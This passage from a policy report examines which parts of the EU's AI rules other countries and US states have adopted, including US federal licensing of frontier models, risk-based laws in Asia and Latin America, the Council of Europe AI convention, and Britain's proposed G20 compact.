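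Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The federal government had thus already taken frontier models off the market, while the EU had not yet used its power to do so. Crediting the EU with a delayed release or an extra test now requires ruling out the US government as the cause. That will be difficult, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

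Federal policy also limits what US states can borrow from the EU. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An EU-style law in Ohio would face the threat of a federal lawsuit as well as the usual lobbying.

### What travelled and what stayed behind

Risk categories and transparency duties are the parts of the EU's AI rules that appear most often in laws elsewhere. South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru all have rules that sort AI by risk and require some kind of notice or labelling. A legislature can easily copy a list of sensitive uses, and a company can add a notice without changing its software. It is uncertain how much of this came from the EU, because notices are an obvious response to chatbots and deepfakes.

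Of the EU's requirements, AI laws elsewhere have borrowed checks before a product reaches the market least often. Vietnam is the main exception. New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases, Colorado removed its assessment requirements, and South Korea lets companies classify their own AI systems. A country that wants outside checks needs technical standards and qualified testers.

Independent inspectors are also rare. In South Korea and Vietnam, the science ministry both promotes and supervises AI, and Kazakhstan has given both jobs to its AI ministry. An official who has promised to build a national AI industry has reason not to take its products off the market. Brazil's bill would instead put AI under its data protection authority, which has already stopped Meta once.

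### Treaties and summits

The EU has also tried to spread its approach through international agreements. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. In September 2024 it opened a convention on AI for signature that requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, but it had none by the end of 2025.

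Almada suggests that the EU tried to shape the convention during the negotiations. The final text is looser than the AI Act. It obliges governments to address risks from private companies but lets them choose how, and it has no conformity assessments or fines. CEPA notes that Switzerland plans to apply the convention by changing existing laws instead of copying the Act. The convention may therefore give governments a respectable alternative to EU-style legislation.

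In 2023 the G7, with the EU taking part, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It may be another common source for the EU's Code and California's law. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can bind companies.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Most national laws lack independent checks, but Britain has not yet proposed who would carry them out or what would happen to a country that refused. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain is asking other countries to agree on checks that British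 law does not yet require.
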